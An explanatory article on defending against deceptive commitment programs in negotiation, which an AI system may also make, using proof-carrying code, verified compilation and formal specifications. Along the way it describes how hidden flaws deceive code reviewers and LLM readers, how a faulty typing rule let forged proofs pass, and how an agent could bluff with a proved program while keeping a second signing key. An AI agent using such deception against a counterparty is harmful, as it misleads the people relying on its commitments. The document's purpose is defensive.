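# Proof-Carrying Code and Verified Compilation as Defenses Against Deceptive Commitment Programs

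## What does a deceptive commitment program do, and why is reading its code not enough?

A commitment program is code that an agent gives the other side in a negotiation, saying that this code alone will decide which offers the agent accepts. The agent may be a company, a state, or an AI system acting for either. A deceptive commitment program looks binding but leaves its owner a way to act otherwise.

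One defense is for the party that supplies the program (the committing agent) to also supply a formal proof that the program does what it is supposed to do. The party deciding whether to rely on the program (the counterparty) then has a machine check the proof. George Necula and Peter Lee introduced this idea in computer security in 1996 as proof-carrying code, a way to run a program safely without trusting its supplier. Verified compilation, a companion technique, carries a guarantee about the source code over to the machine code that a processor runs.

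Binding oneself can be an advantage. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a buyer who would pay $20,000 for a house if pressed. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, and shows the bet to the seller, who can now take $16,000 or lose the sale. This works only if the buyer cannot undo the bet and the seller can plainly see it.

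Disclosed code seems to offer both. Tennenholtz introduced the theory of program equilibrium in 2004, in which players submit programs that read each other's source code before they act. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) points out that this theory mostly assumes players can access each other's code without spending resources. *Conditional Recall* (2025) adds that such commitments are problematic when the other side cannot fully inspect the code, or when the owner can change it after inspection.

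### Dividing 100 units

Two agents, A and B, have 100 units to divide. A shows B a program and claims the program will refuse any deal that gives A less than 60. B can concede and take 40, or hold out for an even split. Holding out gets B 50 if A is bluffing, but if the commitment is real, there is no deal and both get nothing.

| | The commitment is real | The commitment is a bluff |
|---|---|---|
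| B concedes | A 60, B 40 | A 60, B 40 |
| B holds out | A 0, B 0 | A 50, B 50 |

Let *p* be B's estimate of the probability that the commitment is real. Conceding gives B 40 either way, while holding out gives B 50(1 − *p*) on average. So B does at least as well by conceding when 40 ≥ 50(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* ≥ 0.2.

That threshold is low enough that a counterparty that thinks the program is 75% likely to be fake still concedes, and A gets 60 instead of 50. The threshold rises with A's demand. For a demand of *d* units above an even split, the required probability that the program is real is *d*/50, which is 10% for a demand of 55 and 80% for a demand of 90.

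The right-hand column of the table also shows why A would rather look bound than be bound. If B holds out, a bluffing A can back down and get 50, while an A that is really bound gets 0. A therefore loses nothing by bluffing within this one game. It may lose in later games because, as Schelling observed, giving way can expose the earlier commitment as a fraud and make the other side doubt the next one. Agents that meet only once, or that can come back under a new name, don't face this risk.

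### Conceding only to proved commitments

Suppose B's rule is to concede if the program comes with a valid proof and to hold out otherwise. If A knows this rule, it gains nothing by bluffing, because an unproved program gets A the same 50 it would have had with no program.

Sometimes a real commitment will arrive without a proof, because A didn't know of the rule, couldn't produce a proof, or ran out of time. B then holds out against a program that will not concede, and gets 0 instead of the 40 it would have got by conceding. If a share *q* of unproved programs are real, B averages 50(1 − *q*) against them, so the rule beats conceding to everybody only while *q* is below 0.2. The rule should lower *q*, since an A that knows of it has no reason to commit without a proof, but A has to learn of it before committing. Schelling made the general point that one should show disbelief in a threat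 before the other side commits to it, because once the committed threat arrives "it does no good to be incredulous, or out of town".

The rule also doesn't stop an A that really binds itself to demanding 60, and proves it, from getting 60. If binding and proving become easy, B may meet more such demands than before. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use" because it helps parties who could not otherwise trust each other but also enables extortion and brinkmanship. B gains 10 units from the rule against each A that would have bluffed and can't, or won't, really bind itself.

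### What a reader of the code can miss

All this would be unnecessary if B could tell whether the program binds by reading it. Programming contests have shown how badly reading can fail. In 2020 the team behind Solidity, a language for blockchain contracts, ran one about upgrade mechanisms, which let someone replace a contract's code later. Solidity (2020) asked entrants for a mechanism that seems to restrain everyone but has a hidden flaw that leaves a single account in control, which is close to a definition of a deceptive commitment program.

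In Robert M C Forster's winning entry, the contract's owner can propose new code, which is supposed to take effect one month later so that everyone else has a month's warning. The only visible oddity is that the program stores the date as a month and a day instead of a timestamp. Solidity (2020) explained in announcing the winners that the trick uses invisible characters that reverse the direction of text. The language allows them only in comments. Forster used them to end a comment "from right to left", so that the editor displays the code after it in a different order from the one the compiler reads. As a result, the program swaps the day and month, and the upgrade takes effect much earlier than promised.

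A language can close this hole by forbidding direction changes that run past the end of a comment, but the winner of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest needed no strange characters. The task was to write software for a disarmament treaty, a function that compares the radiation spectrum of a warhead with a reference and answers only yes or no. In the winning entry, which is 66 lines long and which Linus Åkesson describes in *Faking Fissile Material* (2016), two files use the same name for a number type, but the name means an eight-byte number in one file and a four-byte number in the other. *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2016) explains that the comparison therefore reads only the first half of the spectrum and squashes large and small values close together. A country could leave a little fissile material in a fake warhead, add another source that shows up in the unread half,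 and pass. Each file looks ordinary by itself. The contest also gave extra points for flaws that the author could pass off as honest mistakes if they were found. In bargaining, likewise, a B that finds the way out may still be unable to show that A put it there on purpose.

AI systems can now do this reading well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models 239 programs that play a repeated cooperation game and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model was right about 88% of the time, and about 84% after the researchers scrambled every name in the code. Newer models surely do better. But nobody wrote those 239 programs to fool a reader, whereas a bluffing A can test draft after draft on the model that B is likely to use.

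B can be bluffed even with a good reader, because B concedes whenever the chance that a commitment is real exceeds 20%. Suppose the reader correctly identifies 88% of real commitments and 88% of fake ones, and only one program in twenty is real. After the reader approves a program, the chance that it is real rises from 5% to about 28% (0.044 out of 0.158). B therefore concedes, although nearly three in four of the approved programs are bluffs.

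Some evidence points the other way. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some of their agents to deceive where it helped, including through the presentation or logic of their code, and these agents did not do substantially better than their opponents. In those games, though, agents rewrote their programs over ten rounds and could study their opponent's previous program before writing the next one, whereas B sees A's program only once.

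### No procedure judges every program

Even a more skilled reader would face a theoretical limit. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioral property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A property is behavioral if it depends on what the program does rather than how its text looks.

In the bargaining case, no procedure can determine, for every program, whether that program ever accepts less than 60. For any computation, we can write a program that first runs the computation silently and then, if it finishes, accepts 50. This program accepts less than 60 exactly when the computation finishes. A procedure that worked for every program could therefore determine whether any given computation finishes, and Turing proved that no procedure can do that for all computations.

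Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives an example that is easy to adapt to commitment programs. Suppose A's program refuses everything below 60 while it searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and accepts an equal split if it finds one. A's commitment then holds only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. The code is short and easy to read, but reading it more carefully won't show whether the conjecture is true. A deadline on the negotiation makes the question answerable in principle, but Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is right about every program must take about as long as the deadline on some of them.

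A can still prove something about one program. Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about all programs, but A needs to be right about only one, which A gets to choose. If the program consists of one test (accept when the offer gives A 60 or more, otherwise refuse), the proof has two cases and is easy to follow. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) similarly argues that being certain an AI system has some trait requires a mathematical proof, and that such a proof may well be possible for certain systems and traits.

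The harder task also falls to A, as it should. A has to search for a proof, which may go on forever, while B only has to check the proof, which always ends. However, some real commitments have no proof that B's machine would accept. Pérez-Acle shows how to build one against any checker that never errs. The program looks for an accepted proof of its own good behavior and misbehaves if it finds one. Because the checker never errs, no such proof can exist, so the program behaves forever but is never certified. Ordinary code is rarely like this. In a test on all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language, methods that never wrongly approve a program determined whether the program ever performs a forbidden operation in 98.2% of cases. Negotiation software is much longer than four instructions, but an A that wants B to believe it has every reason to keep its program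 simple.

### The parts of a proved commitment

A compiler translates the source code that people write into a binary, the machine code that the processor runs. A will usually show B the source, but only the binary determines whether an offer is accepted or refused.

A specification is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what the program is proved to do. The statement "in every run, the program accepts an offer only if it gives A at least 60" could be formalized into one, but "A drives a hard bargain" is too vague. If someone had demanded a proof that Forster's contract always waits a month, nobody could have produced a valid one, because the claim is false.

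A formal proof is a finite list of steps, each following by a fixed rule from the axioms or from earlier steps. Checking one requires no judgment, so machines can do it easily, though people find it tedious.

The proof checker is the small program that goes through those steps and accepts or rejects the proof. Some checkers have a core of fewer than a thousand lines. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why, so B can rely on a proof that passes even if it comes from a party B distrusts.

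The trusted computing base is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but that the proof does not cover. It includes the proof checker, the compiler if the proof is about source code, and whatever assures B that A runs the program A showed.

Specifications combine safety and liveness properties. A safety property requires that some bad event never happens, such as A's program accepting 50. A liveness property requires that some event eventually happens, such as the program closing the deal after B concedes. A finite record of a run can show that a safety property has failed, but it can't show that a liveness property has failed, because the required event might still happen later. B needs both kinds of property. A program that refuses every offer meets the safety requirement of never accepting less than 60, but B would get nothing by conceding to it.

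## How does proof-carrying code let a recipient check a program it did not write?

Proof-carrying code began as a way to protect operating systems. Code often runs faster inside an operating system's protected memory than outside it, but one bad instruction there can overwrite anything on the machine. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed that an operating system could safely run a stranger's code there if the stranger also supplied a proof. Their scheme has four steps.

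1. The recipient publishes a *safety policy*, which lays down what a program may do and which rules a proof may use.
2. The supplier feeds its binary into a *verification-condition generator* (a formula generator, for short), which is a fixed procedure that belongs to the policy. Out comes one logical formula. If the formula is true, the binary obeys the policy.
3. The supplier proves the formula and sends the binary together with the proof.
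4. The recipient feeds the binary it received into the same formula generator, and checks that the proof proves the formula that comes out.

The recipient never relies on a formula from the supplier. If it did, the supplier could send a true but irrelevant one, such as 2 + 2 = 4, with a valid proof.

### The recipient writes the policy

For the same reason, the recipient has to choose the policy. In the negotiation over 100 units, B should decide what A has to prove about its program. Necula and Lee also considered letting the supplier propose a policy, which the recipient would accept only after establishing that it implies the recipient's own basic requirements. A could propose a policy this way, but B would still have to check whether it rules out the bluffs that worry B.

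Besides the formula generator, a policy lists the logical and arithmetic rules that a proof may use. It also contains a *precondition*, a statement that the recipient promises to make true before it starts the program. It may also have a *postcondition*, which must be true when the program ends.

Necula and Lee's example is an operating system that keeps a table with one entry per user. Each entry is two numbers in neighboring memory cells, a tag and a data value. A user may supply a program that works on that user's own entry. The program may read both numbers, but it may change the data value only if the tag is not zero, and it may not touch the rest of the table. Before starting the program, the operating system puts the address of the tag into r0, a register (one of the few storage slots inside the processor). The data value is 8 bytes later, at address r0 + 8.

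Let rd(*a*) mean that the program may read address *a*, let wr(*a*) mean that it may write there, and let mem[*a*] be the number at address *a*. The precondition is then:

rd(r0), and rd(r0 + 8), and if mem[r0] ≠ 0 then wr(r0 + 8).

To define a violation, Necula and Lee imagined a variant of the DEC Alpha, a workstation processor of the time. Before every read or write, the imaginary processor tests whether the policy allows it, and gets stuck forever if it does not. A program is safe if it never gets stuck. The real Alpha has no such tests, but if a proof shows that every test would succeed, the program behaves the same on both processors, and the real one can run it at full speed.

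### From seven instructions to a proof

The program below adds 1 to the data value if the tag permits it. Necula and Lee wrote it in a roundabout way to show that the tricks programmers use for speed don't interfere with a proof. The formula generator produces the last column, which is easiest to read from the bottom up.

| Line | Instruction | What must be true just before it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | r1 := r0 + 8 | rd(r0 + 8); rd(r0 + 8 − 8); if mem[r0 + 8 − 8] ≠ 0 then wr(r0 + 8) |
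| 2 | r0 := mem[r0 + 8] | rd(r0 + 8); rd(r1 − 8); if mem[r1 − 8] ≠ 0 then wr(r1) |
| 3 | r2 := mem[r1 − 8] | rd(r1 − 8); if mem[r1 − 8] ≠ 0 then wr(r1) |
| 4 | r0 := r0 + 1 | if r2 ≠ 0 then wr(r1) |
| 5 | if r2 = 0, go to line 7 | if r2 ≠ 0 then wr(r1) |
| 6 | mem[r1] := r0 | wr(r1) |
| 7 | return | nothing |

The program ends at line 7, and this policy has no postcondition, so nothing needs to be true there. Line 6 writes to the address in r1, so the program must have permission to write to that address. Line 5 skips the write when r2 is zero, so the program needs that permission only when r2 is not zero. Line 4 changes only r0, which doesn't occur in the condition, so the condition stays the same.

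Line 3 loads r2 from address r1 − 8. The program must have permission to read that address, and mem[r1 − 8] replaces r2 in the rest of the condition. Line 2 adds another read. Line 1 sets r1 to r0 + 8, so r0 + 8 replaces r1 everywhere.

The proof must show that the precondition implies the condition at line 1, whatever r0 and the memory contain. Since r0 + 8 − 8 is r0, the condition at line 1 simplifies to rd(r0 + 8), rd(r0), and "if mem[r0] ≠ 0 then wr(r0 + 8)", all of which are in the precondition.

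The Alpha's registers hold 64 bits and wrap around like a car's odometer, so adding 8 to a number and then subtracting 8 gives back the original only if it fitted into 64 bits. The full precondition therefore includes this condition. Necula and Lee's theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, found the whole proof by itself.

They also proved a general theorem about any program whose formula has a proof. If the program starts in a state that satisfies the precondition, then at every later moment either it has finished and the postcondition is true, or it can take another step on the imaginary processor. This is a safety property, so a program that runs forever without touching forbidden memory also satisfies it.

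### Checking a proof by checking types

Programming languages give each piece of data a type, and a type checker rejects any operation on data of the wrong type, such as adding a number to a name. Necula and Lee wrote their proofs in the Edinburgh Logical Framework, a notation in which every formula is a type and a proof of the formula is an expression of that type, so checking a proof means checking the type of an expression.

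A proof of "P implies Q", for example, is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. The precondition above supplies one such function, which turns a proof that the tag is not zero into a proof that the program may write the data value. Applying the function to a proof of something else is a type error. The recipient checks a complete proof by computing the type of the expression it received and comparing that type with the formula it generated.

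Necula and Lee's checker was about five pages of C code, and it checked the proof for the seven-line program in 1.4 milliseconds. They said that a programmer who distrusts the public version could easily write their own.

### Why tampering doesn't help, and signatures aren't needed

Suppose someone deletes line 5 of the seven-line program after the supplier has written the proof. The program then writes the data value regardless of the tag, and the last part of the formula becomes wr(r0 + 8), with no "if". The old proof doesn't prove this new formula, and nobody can write a proof that does, because the precondition permits the write only when the tag is not zero.

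If they change line 4 instead, so that the program adds 2 rather than 1, the formula stays the same because it doesn't depend on which number the program writes. The old proof still passes. The altered program puts a different number into the table, but it still touches only the memory it is allowed to. In general, as Necula and Lee argued, an alteration either makes the check fail or leaves a program that obeys the policy. Altering the proof doesn't help an attacker either, since the recipient accepts only a valid proof of the formula it generated.

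However, an alteration that obeys the policy may still do harm that the policy doesn't cover. If B's policy covered only memory, A could change a 60 in its program to a 50 and the same proof might well pass.

B can check a proof without relying on anybody's authority, which a digital signature does not allow. A's signature would tell B that the program comes from A, but B already knows that and distrusts A. Necula and Lee noted that people can sign an unsafe program as easily as a safe one. B might put more faith in a signature from a respected third party, but Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), called such schemes weak because they depend on personal authority. Even trusted people may turn out to be malicious, and they and the compilers they write sometimes make errors.

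### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tried the scheme on packet filters, small programs that check each packet of data arriving from a network and decide whether to pass it to an application. Operating systems run these filters inside the system's own memory because packets arrive so often. The policy let a filter read the packet, and read and write 16 bytes of scratch memory. It also allowed only forward jumps, so every filter would finish.

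The researchers wrote four filters by hand in assembly language, a readable form of machine code. The sizes below include the code, its proof and a table of the rules the proof uses.

| What the filter accepts | Instructions | Total size (bytes) | Time to check (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
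| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. Finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds, thousands of times longer than checking it. The theorem prover, which Necula and Lee admitted was a toy, sometimes got stuck until a person supplied a missing arithmetic fact, such as that a number greater than zero is also at least zero.

They then ran the filters on 200,000 packets they had recorded from a busy network at Carnegie Mellon University, and compared the filters' speed with that of equivalent filters made safe by other methods. The Berkeley Packet Filter, which interprets each filter step by step and checks it as it runs, was about ten times slower. Filters in a safe subset of the language Modula-3 were also slower, partly because the programmer could not tell the compiler that every packet has at least 64 bytes, so the compiler kept checks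 that the proofs made unnecessary.

The fairest comparison is with Software Fault Isolation, which inserts run-time checks into machine code, because Necula and Lee applied it to the same hand-written filters. The filters ran about 25% faster without the checks. The much larger gain over the Berkeley filters comes mostly from running machine code directly instead of interpreting it.

Faster execution soon makes up for the time spent checking the proof. For the TCP filter, this happened after 1,200 packets compared with the Berkeley version, 10,500 compared with Modula-3, and 28,000 compared with Software Fault Isolation. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so even 28,000 packets took less than half a minute.

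Speed will rarely matter to B, since a commitment program may have only a few offers to judge. B benefits more from being able to check a proof on its own machine before conceding anything. Run-time checks on A's program would have to take place on A's machine, where B can't see whether they happen.

### Loops and certifying compilers

None of the four filters contains a loop. If a program has one, working backward through it circles the loop without ever reaching the beginning, so the supplier has to add a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true every time the program returns to the start of the loop. The formula then has separate parts: the invariant is true when the loop begins, each round keeps it true, and it implies whatever must be true when the loop ends.

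Necula and Lee tested this on a 39-instruction routine that computes checksums for internet packets. The package was 1,610 bytes and took 3.6 milliseconds to check. They had to write the invariant by hand, and they considered invariants the main obstacle to producing proofs automatically. They also warned that a proof can in principle be exponentially larger than its program, especially if the program has many "if" tests in a row, although none of their examples had this problem.

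Invariants are easy to find when the policy is only about types. The invariant is then generally just a list of the types of the registers in use, which a compiler for a typed language already has. Necula gave the example of a routine that adds up the numbers in a list. Its invariant is that one register holds a list and another holds an integer.

This led to *certifying compilers*, which translate a program and write the proof at the same time. Touchstone did this for a safe subset of C, and Special J, from Cedilla Systems, did it for Java. Unlike a verified compiler, which comes with one proof about everything it will produce, a certifying compiler can have many bugs without endangering the recipient. It can't produce a valid proof for unsafe code.

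### The faulty rule in Special J

These systems still required the recipient to trust a lot of code. *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel, 2001) notes that the formula generator from Cedilla Systems was 23,000 lines long, and that an error in it would lead both sides to prove and check the wrong formula. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) puts the trusted part of Special J at 36,000 lines in total.

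The recipient also had to trust the typing rules. Under one simple rule, if *x* is the address of a pair of values, then the value at *x* has the type of the pair's first member. Necula reported in a later textbook chapter, also titled *Proof-Carrying Code*, that a proof for Java could use about 150 such rules. The designers of these systems had argued for their rules on paper, sometimes only for simplified versions, and no machine had checked the arguments.

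League (2002), in *A Type-Preserving Compiler Infrastructure*, reported that a "faulty axiom" among Special J's rules had gone unnoticed for more than three years, and called it a major security hole.

The error involved how Java programs call methods, the procedures that belong to an object. An object contains data and the address of a table of its methods. To call a method on object *x*, the program looks up the method in *x*'s table and runs it on *x*. The rules of Special J also allowed a program to run a method from *x*'s table on another object *y*, as long as both objects belonged to the same general class. But *x* may belong to a more specialized class, whose methods expect data that *y* doesn't have.

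League showed how an attacker could use this. Objects of one class hold the address of an array, and their method writes a number into that array. Objects of another class hold an ordinary integer in the same place. If a program takes the method from an object of the first class and runs it on an object of the second, the method treats the integer as an address and writes to memory there. The attacker can therefore choose where to write by choosing the integer.

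In *A Simple Typed Intermediate Language for Object-Oriented Languages*, Chen and Tarditi (2005) explain the same kind of unsafe call and, citing League, conclude that Special J's type system is unsound.

An ordinary Java program would never contain such a call, because the language cannot express it. An attacker would have to write the machine code by hand and attach a proof that uses the faulty rule. The proof would follow the published rules at every step, so even a perfect proof checker would accept it. If A were bluffing, it would look for this kind of error, because it would need a valid-looking proof of a false statement and could study B's rules for as long as it liked.

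### Starting from the processor's instructions

Appel removed both the formula generator and the typing rules from the trusted part. His *foundational* version of proof-carrying code starts from a general logic with a few axioms of arithmetic, enough to build most of modern mathematics. In this logic, he defined what each processor instruction does.

The state of the machine is a pair (*r*, *m*), where *r* gives the content of each register and *m* the content of each memory address. An instruction is a relation between the state before it and the state after it. Take the instruction that loads register *i* from the address obtained by adding *c* to register *j*. It leads from (*r*, *m*) to (*r*′, *m*′) if:

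- *r*′(*i*) = *m*(*r*(*j*) + *c*), so register *i* now holds the number from that address;
- the other registers and the memory stay the same;
- the policy allows the program to read address *r*(*j*) + *c*.

The last condition turns the description of the processor into a safety policy, because no next state exists if the program tries to read a forbidden address. Appel could then define a program as safe if, wherever it sits in memory, every state it can reach has a next state. Necula and Lee's imaginary processor uses the same idea, but Appel's definition is part of the logic, and the supplier proves directly that the sequence of numbers making up the binary is safe.

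Typing rules are still useful for finding such a proof, but the supplier now has to prove each rule from the definitions of the instructions, and the recipient's checker verifies these proofs too. A rule like the faulty one in Special J would fail this check. The supplier can also use a new type system, or an entirely new kind of argument, without asking the recipient to add rules. This would suit bargaining, where B can't foresee how A's program will work or how A will want to argue about it.

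Appel and colleagues reported that the trusted part had shrunk to 2,668 lines. The checker is 803 lines of C, more than half of which only read the text of the definitions. It uses no program libraries, because an attacker might exploit an error in one. The other 1,865 lines are logic. Of these, 1,465 describe Sun Microsystems' Sparc processor, 295 contain the rules of logic and arithmetic, and 105 define safety.

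Appel and colleagues cited an estimate that early web browsers with Java had one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, Special J's 36,000 trusted lines would contain about twelve such bugs, and the foundational system's 2,668 lines about one. The comparison is crude, but it probably understates the small system's advantage, since a person can closely read all 2,668 lines.

Reading the definitions matters as much as reading the checker, because if the description of the Sparc contains an error, a valid proof may be about a processor that doesn't exist. Appel and colleagues also stressed that the recipient must control the statement of the theorem, including every definition it uses, and that the adversary should supply only the proof.

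Reducing what the recipient must trust requires the supplier to prove more. The researchers tested the checker on a 287,285-line proof of general lemmas, intended for later use with real Sparc programs. Checking the proof's types took 9.4 seconds on a 1 GHz computer. The project ran from 1999 to 2005. According to Princeton University's *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, a history of the project, by the end the researchers had all the components needed to compile Standard ML programs into Sparc machine code with a machine-checkable proof of memory safety.

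Necula conceded that his own architecture was more complex than Appel's and "somewhat less trustworthy". However, it required less of the supplier and had already worked on very large programs, so it may be the better choice for an operating system running ordinary software. Appel's foundational version suits B better because A's program can be short, which limits the extra proving.

### From memory safety to bargaining

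These systems mostly proved memory and type safety, meaning that the program stays within its permitted memory, treats each piece of data according to its type, and executes only legal instructions. A program that secretly accepts 50 can meet all of these conditions, so B could insist on a proof of the kind that Special J produced, check it correctly, and still not know whether A was bluffing.

The method can also handle other properties. Necula and Lee suggested policies on the use of shared resources, such as requiring a program to release a lock before it finishes. For bargaining, B could publish the postcondition that if the program ends with the answer "accept", then the offer gave A at least 60.

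Suppose A's program accepts the offer if it is at least 60. Working backward from the postcondition, we get the formula "if the offer is at least 60, then the offer is at least 60", which is trivial to prove. If A changes the 60 in the program to 50, the formula becomes "if the offer is at least 50, then the offer is at least 60". This is false, so A can't prove it, and the check fails. A memory policy might have let the same change through.

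Certifying compilers would help A much less with longer programs. A program that negotiates over many rounds has a loop, and its invariant has to describe offers and earlier rounds, which a compiler can't infer from the types. For difficult proofs, Necula and Lee advised adding run-time checks, which make the program slower but easier to reason about. A could place a final test just before the program sends its answer, turning any acceptance below 60 into a refusal. Then A would need to prove only that the test works and that the rest of the program can't jump past it or overwrite it. Memory safety is a large part of that proof, so the older work would be useful here even though it doesn't deal with offers.

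However good the policy is, a negotiation differs from proof-carrying code in who runs the program. In proof-carrying code, the recipient, here the operating system, runs the same binary it checked and makes the precondition true by putting the right address into r0. In a negotiation, A runs the program on A's own machine, and B has only a copy.

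## What would have to be proved about a bargaining commitment?

A claims that its program will refuse any deal that gives A less than 60 of the 100 units. Stating this formally enough for a proof checker takes several clauses, some of them about A's machines and signing keys rather than the program.

### Never accepting less than 60

Suppose A's program opens by demanding 75 and lowers its demand by 5 after each offer it refuses, but never below 60. In the program below, *x* is the amount an offer gives A, and *d* is the current demand.

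1. Set *d* to 75.
2. Repeat lines 3 to 5 until the deadline.
3. Read the next offer, *x*.
4. If *x* ≥ *d*, output "accept *x*" and stop.
5. Otherwise output "refuse", and set *d* to *d* − 5 or 60, whichever is larger.

The safety property is that, for every sequence of incoming messages and every amount *x*, the program outputs "accept *x*" only if *x* ≥ 60.

B can't establish this by testing. Even if offers are whole numbers from 0 to 100, there are about a hundred billion billion possible sequences of ten offers. A proof can cover every sequence, however long, by using the loop invariant *d* ≥ 60:

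- The invariant is true when the loop begins, because 75 ≥ 60.
- Each round keeps it true, because only line 5 changes *d*, and line 5 never sets *d* below 60.
- The program accepts *x* only if *x* ≥ *d*. Since *d* ≥ 60, it follows that *x* ≥ 60.

If A is bluffing, line 5 might subtract 5 each time. B could then keep offering an even split, and the program would accept it the sixth time. Five tests wouldn't reveal this, but the proof fails at the second step, because a demand of 60 becomes 55. A cleverer invariant wouldn't help A, since the property is now false.

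### A program that never answers

A program that never outputs anything also has this safety property, just like one that refuses every offer. In *The proof is in the spec*, an article for the verification company Runtime Verification, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) warn that a theorem can be "true and useless", for example because the program never reaches the interesting state.

So we add a liveness property requiring that if the program reads an offer of 60 or more before the deadline, and hasn't already accepted one, it accepts that offer before the deadline.

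The haggling program doesn't have this property. If B concedes immediately and offers A 60, the program refuses because its demand is still 75. B would have to make the same offer four times. A can fix this by setting *d* to 60 in line 1, after which line 5 leaves it there. The invariant is now *d* = 60. The safety proof requires *d* to be at least 60, and the liveness proof requires it to be at most 60, which ensures that line 4 accepts every offer B was told would be enough.

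The deadline turns the liveness property into a safety property, because a record that runs past the deadline can show that the program failed to accept. B is better off with the deadline, since a program that only has to accept "eventually" could take arbitrarily long.

A proof about A's program can't fully guarantee that the program meets a deadline, though. A can prove that the program executes only a few instructions between reading an offer of 60 and accepting it, but how long those instructions take depends on A's machine, which A can also switch off.

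### What a proof about the program can't cover

Even if the program has both properties, A can settle for 50 by replacing the program after B has inspected it, or by bypassing it and having an employee sign the deal. A binding commitment also has to rule out both of these.

| Clause | What must be true | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | The program outputs "accept *x*" only if *x* ≥ 60. | The program |
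| Answer | If the program reads an offer of 60 or more, and hasn't already accepted one, its next output accepts that offer. | The program |
| Timing | B's offers reach the program, and its answers reach B, before the deadline. | The whole system |
| No replacement | Until the deadline, A answers offers with this program and no other. | The whole system |
| Sole signature | Until the deadline, nobody signs a deal for A unless the program has accepted that deal. | The whole system |

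No proof about the program alone can establish the sole-signature clause, because two companies could run identical copies of the program and differ in who can sign. In one company, the program controls the only key that can sign deals. In the other, a manager has a second key and will sign for 50 if B holds out. Anything A can prove about the program is true in both companies, but the sole-signature clause is true only in the first. The same argument works for replacement, since one company's machine could allow updates while the other's doesn't, and for timing.

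A can prove that if the system clauses are true, A never gets less than 60 in a deal. Suppose they are true and somebody signs a deal that gives A the amount *x*. Then the program that A showed B accepted the deal, and that program accepts only amounts of at least 60, so *x* is at least 60. This proof doesn't show that the system clauses are true, since it is just as valid if they are false.

This is a problem for B's rule of conceding only to proved commitments. A bluffing A can write a program that refuses everything below 60, attach a valid proof, and secretly keep a second key. The rule then deters only the very few bluffers who can't produce a proof about a five-line program. B also has to demand good evidence for the system clauses.

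*BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018), a paper on what security proofs are worth, compares a proof's assumptions to the fine print of a legal agreement. Some assumptions are about hardware, some about what an attacker can do, and some about how people set the system up. For example, one proof about the seL4 operating-system kernel shows that information can't leak between programs that the kernel is supposed to isolate, but it assumes that someone has disabled device interrupts to the processor. A user of seL4 who wants that guarantee can disable them, but B has no control over A's keys.

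Murray and van Oorschot also mention the moral hazard of making a proof work by assuming a weaker attacker. In a negotiation, A is both the attacker and the supplier of the proof, so B should expect A to assume a weak attacker.

### Reading the statement instead of the code

B has to read the statement that A proved and every definition it uses, but not A's program or the proof. B has to read these because the proof checker establishes only that the statement follows from the definitions and the axioms. For the table above, B would need exact definitions of an offer, an amount, a deal, the deadline and what counts as signing for A.

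For a five-line program, this is more work than reading the code. But if A's program grew to 50,000 lines, with elaborate forecasts of what B will do next, the clauses to be proved would stay the same. So a proof saves B the most reading when the program is long and the statement is short.

Some theorem statements are long. The seL4 kernel has about 8,700 lines of C, and its main theorem is that, for every input, the code does what its specification requires. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, told Murray and van Oorschot that he needed about a week to understand this theorem well enough to give two lectures on it. But a kernel's specification has to cover everything the kernel does, and B needs only a handful of properties.

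The definitions can be almost as long as the code. Murray and van Oorschot describe a formal model of an ARM processor, which other researchers used to prove that programs can't read each other's data. The model is about 7,000 lines long, not much shorter than seL4.

The model also differs subtly from the real processor. ARM's manual leaves the results of some instructions "UNKNOWN", and such a result may vary from moment to moment. In the model, an unknown result is always the same number, although the model doesn't specify which. Murray and van Oorschot think this probably does no harm to the proofs about reading data, but it could undermine a bargaining commitment. A could write a program that obtains an unknown result twice and accepts 50 if the two differ. Because they never differ in the model, A could prove that the program never accepts less than 60, even though it might accept 50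 on the real processor.

Mathematicians reduce the reading by sharing definitions. Many now write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and keep common definitions in a library called Mathlib. With those definitions, stating the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero, takes one line, as Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations* shows.

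That line means what it should only if Mathlib defines the zeta function correctly. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* describes how the definition was added to the library along with proofs of several known facts about the function, such as that its value at 2 is π²/6. A wrong definition would probably have made some of these facts unprovable. The definitions in a commitment could come with similar tests. For example, B could ask for a proof that the statement forbids A from signing for 59 and allows A to sign for 60.

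### When the proved statement differs from the claim

Recent mathematics has many examples of checked proofs that differ from what people say they prove, although not all of them should worry B. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. OpenAI released the proof as an ordinary paper and in Lean, and the two don't match. For example, one lemma in the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, but the Lean version needs five, which makes it weaker.

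Nobody disputes the main theorem, which the Lean proof establishes by a somewhat different route. This kind of mismatch is harmless for B because B wants to know whether A will accept 50, not which lemmas A used to prove that it won't.

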